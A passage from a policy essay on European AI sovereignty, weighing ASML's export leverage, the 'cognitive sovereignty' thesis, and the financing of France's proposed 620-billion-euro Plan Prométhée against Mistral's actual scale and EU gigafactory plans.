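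Lost sales might matter less if ASML has more orders than machines, because it could sell a withheld machine to someone else. In October 2026 the company reported record sales of 11.7 billion euros and warned that it couldn't keep up with demand from AI (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026). But it would be difficult to find a buyer outside the dispute. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, puts the American share of advanced chip purchases at 80 per cent (Zafar, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, 2026), so a machine sent to Taiwan instead of Arizona would still largely serve American customers.

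Using ASML's monopoly for diplomatic power could eventually destroy the monopoly, because customers who fear a political refusal have a reason to pay for an alternative, however long it takes. *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to the general idea, lists this first among five problems with it.

ASML doesn't seem eager to take on this role. In 2025 its CEO, Christophe Fouquet, wanted Europe to "decide for itself what it wants" and warned that its champions might leave if it didn't support them, according to *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025). But he cautioned against interfering with the global chip industry. In June 2026 he criticised the EU's plans for a new Chips Act. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) summarises his view that deciding who gets chips isn't enough to steer the AI economy, because every region holds only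 part of the chain.

Leicht is right that Europe gets little political benefit from a machine that nobody else can make. The chokepoint is probably most useful for deterring Washington from another cutoff. Using it to win specific concessions would require the Dutch government to risk the most valuable listed company in Europe on behalf of countries that have much less to lose.

### Olessa-Daragon's cognitive sovereignty

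In *La vassalisation cognitive est une menace existentielle*, Olessa-Daragon (2026) argues that the dispute over how much France and Europe should invest in AI is too narrowly economic. He recognises that the meaning of cognitive sovereignty varies with the technology, from brain-computer interfaces to social networks and betting apps designed to capture attention. For AI, he defines it as a state having its own structures for producing intelligence and being able to protect its population from cognitive warfare that aims to degrade people's rationality.

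He derives three conditions from this definition. A state needs frontier models, data centres and chips. It has to train its people's minds, especially their critical thinking, so that they don't become dependent on AI. And it must be able to monitor, detect and stop attacks on their reasoning.

The essay calls cognitive vassalisation an existential threat in its headline, and its introduction warns that Europeans are losing control of their own brains by leaving AI to American giants. The definition and the conditions can't establish this, because they describe what a sovereign state should have, not how lacking it affects people. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, has made a similar claim. Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026) quotes his prediction of a dependence "deeper" than the one on foreign energy, and cognitive as well as industrial, but this is a forecast by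 a politician who has long wanted a stronger European technology industry.

To prove an existential threat, researchers would have to show that heavy use of AI lastingly weakens people's reasoning, that a hostile state can exploit models to make this worse across a whole population, and that the damage could be severe enough to endanger a society's survival or self-government. The June cutoff provides no evidence for any of this. It shows that a government can withdraw a model, which is almost the opposite of using one to influence people.

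Olessa-Daragon's demand for chips and frontier models also needs a justification separate from his theory. European ownership might protect users from deliberate manipulation by a foreign government, but it does nothing about ordinary overreliance, and a cheap and popular national model could increase it. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay misses the same practice whether or not the chatbot is French. His measures on education and detection are easier to defend, because schools can teach critical thinking without a frontier laboratory, and security services can look for manipulation in foreign models as well as domestic ones.

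### Where the policies conflict

Suppose the United States offered the EU a treaty that guaranteed access to American frontier models in return for uninterrupted deliveries of ASML machines. Leicht might consider this a success, since Europe would finally have benefited from its monopoly. Bradford would presumably still want a European fallback for critical uses, because she doesn't trust the United States to keep its word. The treaty would change very little under Olessa-Daragon's definition, because Europeans would still be thinking with the help of foreign models, probably more than before.

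The economist Cristina Caffarra would object to a bargain of this kind for other reasons. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks the idea, from a separate Leicht essay called "Alliance Engine", that European industry should combine its data and expertise with American models. She expects this to lead to further capture by the American laboratories. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, also objects to the belief that Europe should give almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for the big American cloud companies. Her criticism doesn't concern ASML directly, but it raises the question of whether Europe should use the leverage in Leicht's strategy to gain access to American AI or the freedom to do without it.

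Money is another source of conflict. Olessa-Daragon's list of models, data centres and chips covers most of what Bradford's approach would leave Europe free to import. A euro spent on a leading-edge chip factory isn't available for secure public cloud services, or for the research that keeps ASML ahead. Yet Leicht's approach needs some of the same spending, because a European threat to withhold machines is believable only if Europe could survive American retaliation. In 2026 it would struggle to. By Dubach's figures, the EU has 4.8 per cent of the measured performance of the world's AI computing clusters, against 74.5 per cent for the United States, and three American companies supply about 70 per cent of its cloud market.

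Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argue that the EU is wrong to treat cloud computing and AI as two markets, because it can't have sovereignty in AI without sovereignty in the cloud. They describe the largest American cloud companies as both Europe's indispensable suppliers and its competitors. The EU has responded by co-financing large AI data centres, funding groups of companies to build models and steering savings into venture capital. In their view, none of this changes the incentives in a market that the American companies have already captured. A European laboratory might train an excellent model and still depend on an American rival to run it and reach customers.

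This is a serious objection to any policy that begins with models, and it suggests that Bradford's selection should begin with the cloud. It is less damaging to Olessa-Daragon, who includes data centres among his requirements, though data centres alone don't provide a cloud service that companies want to use.

ICLE disagrees about who has to own the infrastructure. It recommends more computing capacity in Europe, under European law and on a scale that would make dependence between allies mutual. It thinks the EU should ask whether a supplier's home government is likely to use the supplier as a weapon and whether the supplier could resist, not just whether the supplier is foreign. The June order is awkward for this position because Washington addressed it to Anthropic, which complied everywhere, so servers on European soil would have made no difference to a customer in Paris.

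## Can Europe afford a frontier AI laboratory of its own?

Europe can probably afford a laboratory that trains good models some way behind the American leaders, because Mistral already does this. Catching up is much harder to finance. Plan Prométhée, a French proposal that Le Grand Continent published in 2026, estimates that entering the race would cost 620 billion euros over three years. President Emmanuel Macron's target for the whole of Europe is only about 50 billion euros over five years.

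### A plan without a government behind it

The review published the first article on the plan, *Opération Prométhée*, on 8 July 2026, eight days after Washington lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The second, *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (2026), followed on 15 September and covers the financing. It is signed by Tristan Claret-Trentelivres, the essayist Raphaël Doan, the AI engineer Aymeric Roucher and Victor Storchan, who had presented Yampolskiy's warnings in the same series. The page's metadata credits Gressani instead.

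The introduction above the second article calls the plan a "decisive" industrial and financial bet, which suggests the editors have some sympathy for it.

The four authors promise that within three years France could be a serious competitor in AI, with strategic independence and all the economic benefits of mastering frontier models. The July article said only that this would take several hundred billion euros of private capital. The September article explains how to raise the money and calls the plan entirely realistic.

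No French government has announced anything on this scale. In July, the news site Atlantico introduced an article with the words "Avec le Plan Prométhée, la France veut" ("with Plan Prométhée, France wants"), as if the plan were official policy. The authors are trying to influence the campaign for the 2027 presidential election, and say the debate is particularly urgent in an electoral season.

Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, reports that five French presidential candidates debated AI on the channel BFMTV on 4 December. All five called for "sovereign" solutions, but they disagreed about taxing AI and about the EU's digital rules. A candidate can support sovereign AI by promising to buy more French software, at a tiny fraction of Prométhée's cost.

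### What 620 billion euros would buy

Spread evenly, the plan would cost about 207 billion euros a year, or roughly 7 per cent of France's gross domestic product. A frontier laboratory has to pay for researchers, chips, data centres and electricity, but salaries are a very small part of the total. Paying 1,000 people a million euros a year each for three years would cost 3 billion euros, less than half a per cent of the budget.

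Computing power makes the plan so expensive. The industry measures the size of a data centre by its electrical power, which limits how many chips it can run. Njeh (2026) reports in *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* that Macron wants Europe to add one gigawatt by the end of 2028, which he estimates will cost about 50 billion euros. At that price, Prométhée's whole budget would buy about 12 gigawatts of data centres.

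*Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), which Doan and Storchan co-wrote for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, had already made such estimates. It argued that France should have at least a tenth as much AI computing capacity as the United States, in line with the relative size of its economy, or 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028. For Europe as a whole, it considered a target of 20 gigawatts by 2030, or 16 per cent of the world's capacity.

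The English version of the paper puts the cost of the French target at 200 to 250 billion euros. The French version from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) puts it at 250 to 300 billion, and the cost of the European target at 600 to 850 billion. The gap between the two versions shows how rough the estimates are. Dividing each cost by the target's capacity in gigawatts gives a range of prices per gigawatt to apply to Prométhée.

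| Where the price comes from | Implied price per gigawatt | What 620 billion euros would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Macron's target, November 2026 | 50 billion euros | 12 gigawatts |
| French target, French version, 2025 | 50 billion euros | 12 gigawatts |
| French target, English version, 2025 | 40 to 42 billion euros | 15 gigawatts |
| European target, 2025 | 30 to 42.5 billion euros | 15 to 21 gigawatts |

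The number of gigawatts matters even more than the price of each. In 2025 the target was based on the size of the French economy. A laboratory that wants to match the best models can't set its target this way, because training a given model takes as much computing in France as in the United States. The shift to matching the best models may explain why the bill more than doubled in 19 months.

The plan's cost depends on how much computing capacity a laboratory needs to compete. If 3 gigawatts were enough, data centres would cost about 150 billion euros at Macron's price. If it needed 20, the full 620 billion wouldn't cover them. Better training methods could reduce that need, but American rivals can use better methods too.

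Electricity is the part France is best placed to supply. Running 12 gigawatts of data centres continuously would take about 105 terawatt-hours a year. France's net electricity exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, so the plan would use more than the whole surplus. Connecting the sites within three years could be harder than generating the power. In a report on AI, the Sénat warns of possible shortages of conventional equipment as well as computing hardware.

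### Who would pay

The plan relies on private money from French savings and international capital, so comparisons with the French state budget are less damaging than they look. In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an extra 655 million euros for AI, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Prométhée would cost almost a thousand times as much, but the plan doesn't call for state funding.

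Savers and investors would have to be persuaded to fund a European laboratory. French households keep much of their savings in life insurance and regulated accounts because they want safety, and a laboratory that may never catch up with its rivals is a risky investment. The state could attract cautious savers with a guarantee, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that private capital was supposed to take.

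International investors are more used to such risks, but relying on them weakens the case for independence. France attracted about 109 billion euros of private AI pledges around its February 2025 summit, a large share of them from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment company Brookfield. Prométhée would need almost six times that amount. If foreign funds supplied most of it, they would expect a say in how the laboratory is run and a share of the profits.

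Prométhée would be harder to fund after the first three years, because chips wear out and become obsolete. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars, of which about 35 billion goes to Nvidia. On those figures, chips and related equipment would make up around 60 per cent of Prométhée's spending on data centres, or some 370 billion euros. If this equipment lasts five years, replacing it would cost about 74 billion euros a year.

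The laboratory would have to earn at least that much before covering electricity, staff or any return to investors. It could sell access to its models and rent out spare computing capacity. Even so, Mistral's current revenue target is 1 billion euros. Nobody knows how large the market for AI will be in 2030, and an investor who expects it to be enormous might reasonably accept the risk. But "entirely realistic" is too strong a description of a plan that depends on this expectation.

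### The objections in Atlantico

In Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (30 July 2026), the economist Julien Pillot made three objections to the plan: France depends on foreign technology, it lacks the funds, and American giants capture the value. The September article answers the second objection, though its authors may not have had Pillot in mind.

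The first is hard to escape. On 1 December, France presented a chip strategy to 2035, with a budget of 550 million euros that already dated from May. Lausson (2026), in *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA*, points out that the strategy's flagship processor will still be made in Taiwan. The strategy favours FD-SOI, which puts a thin layer of insulation under each transistor to reduce current leakage. This suits chips that must save energy, such as those in cars or sensors, but it won't replace the processors that train frontier models.

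Prométhée would therefore begin with an order for hundreds of billions of euros' worth of mostly American-designed chips. Pierre Buhler, the former French diplomat who wrote the essay in La Grande Conversation, compares Europe's digital dependence on the United States with its dependence on American weapons. The comparison fits chips quite well, because a government that has bought an American fighter aircraft can fly it without asking permission each time but still needs parts and replacements.

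Owning chips would still leave France less exposed than renting access to a model, because chips already installed near a French power station would keep running after an order like the one in June. France would be most exposed during the first three years, when the United States could still hold up deliveries and leave the laboratory incomplete.

Pillot's third objection combines two problems. Nvidia would collect a large part of the initial investment whether or not the laboratory produced a good model. American cloud companies might also take a share of later sales, as Kaltheuner and Saari fear for European start-ups in general. A laboratory with its own data centres would be better protected from the cloud companies than most start-ups, but it would still have to find customers, many of whom already buy their software from Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

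On the same day, Atlantico also published a more hopeful article, *La France peut encore rattraper son retard en matière d'IA* (2026), in which Jérôme Clech, an associate researcher at Sciences Po, argues that France can still catch up. The article discusses Mistral's strategic alliances alongside Prométhée's investment in computing. Alliances need much less capital and build on a company that already has models, staff and customers.

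### Mistral, the laboratory Europe already has

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, described the company to the French National Assembly in May 2026. According to the Assembly's record, Mistral had about 1,000 staff, a valuation of 12 billion euros and a revenue target of 1 billion. ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, when it invested 1.3 billion euros in a funding round of 1.7 billion.

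By June 2026 Mistral was in talks with investors at a valuation of 20 billion euros, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*. A valuation is what investors think the company is worth, and most of it isn't money Mistral can spend. Even the full 20 billion euros would pay for less than half a gigawatt of data centre, at Macron's estimate of the cost.

Mensch told the deputies that intelligence is like electricity. He said Mistral uses electricity to produce tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that French electricity produces less carbon than most. France already sells surplus power abroad, and he would like it to sell tokens, which are more valuable. The idea makes some economic sense, although a data centre also needs expensive imported chips to produce them.

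Mensch also thinks it is wrong to separate AI from digital services. AI now drives the growth of the cloud, he said, and earns the high margins that pay for research. The other cloud services are mostly commodities, which a company can build largely from open-source software once it has developed AI. Kaltheuner and Saari also refuse to separate the two, but they would start with the cloud, while Mensch thinks a successful AI company can expand into cloud services.

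Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument. When a ministry decides it can't use an American model for sensitive work, Mistral is often the first French alternative. Rules that reserve contracts or computing capacity for European companies would help Mistral even if its models were weaker than its competitors'. He may still be right about dependence on American suppliers, but governments should check his estimates of Europe's chances against other evidence.

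The review was fairly sceptical when Mistral released a major new model. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) covered the launch of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. The model has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Mistral presented it as at the forefront of open-weight models. Mensch had announced it the day before with a clip of a French athlete's unexpected comeback, after weeks of statements meant to correct the impression that Europe was far behind. Saillofest calls the publicity spectacular and ambitious, and the technical side a little less so.

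Its headline nonetheless puts France third in the world, behind the United States and China. An image made for the item ranks countries by the "intelligence" of their frontier models. This probably refers to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a model's scores on several tests into one number.

France's third place in a ranking of countries by their best model makes Mistral's position look stronger than it is. A dozen American and Chinese models could outperform Mistral's, yet those two countries would fill only the first two places. Few other countries have a company that trains large models from scratch, so France could come third with a model far behind the leader. The ranking also omits the gap in performance and price, which matters to customers choosing a model. It is more useful as evidence that Europe has AI developers of its own.

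### What governments are actually paying for

French public money is going mainly to AI adoption and modest support for companies. The Sénat puts the national AI strategy at 2.4 billion euros. The Next Web describes Lecornu's 655 million euros as additional to existing efforts, and franceinfo reports that a million civil servants will get an AI assistant. The government hasn't said who will build it. A contract of this size could give Mistral steady income, but an assistant for drafting letters doesn't need a frontier model.

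The EU is trying to share the cost of computing. Its AI factories give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and in 2025 the Commission proposed a 20 billion euro fund for up to five larger sites, called gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The name is a little misleading, because each site would use roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, including cooling and networks, and all five together would need no more than about one gigawatt.

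A French group called AION wants to build one of them. EDF, the state-owned electricity company, says it belongs to the group, along with the telecoms groups iliad and Orange, the computer manufacturer Bull, the consultancy Capgemini and several others. The members want European companies to be able to train and run models without losing sovereignty or control over performance and cost.

Damien Lucas, who runs iliad's cloud business Scaleway, told the French start-up publication Maddyness that the gigafactory project was an opportunity to reverse a situation in which 80 per cent of the world's computing power is on American soil (*iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together*, 2026). One gigafactory can't do that, though it might make computing cheaper for smaller companies. Maddyness lists Hugging Face, which Nvidia now owns, as a participant, but EDF does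 not. If Maddyness is right, a bid for European independence includes a subsidiary of its main American supplier.

Stargate, a single American data-centre project, has an announced budget of 500 billion dollars, several times what Macron wants to raise for all of Europe.

Macron's target of one gigawatt of computing capacity is the official target closest to what Mistral needs. He said in November that the capacity would let Mistral "stay in the competition", or even go further, and he wants to reserve part of Europe's computing capacity for European companies. A public-private fund for large investments already exists, and he has proposed another for technological sovereignty but has not said how large it would be. He also hopes for support from the next EU budget, so other member states could ask why their contributions should help a French company.

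Industrial customers might provide some of the money. Macron invited ASML, Airbus, BMW and Mistral, among others, to a summit in Paris on 2 December. The next day, *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens pour défier les États-Unis* (Yehaiten, 2026) reported that he had brought eight large European companies together around AI. Long-term orders from such companies could help Mistral borrow money for data centres, because lenders would know that customers had committed to using them. But a carmaker competing with American and Chinese rivals will want the best model it can get, and may stop paying for a European one that falls behind.
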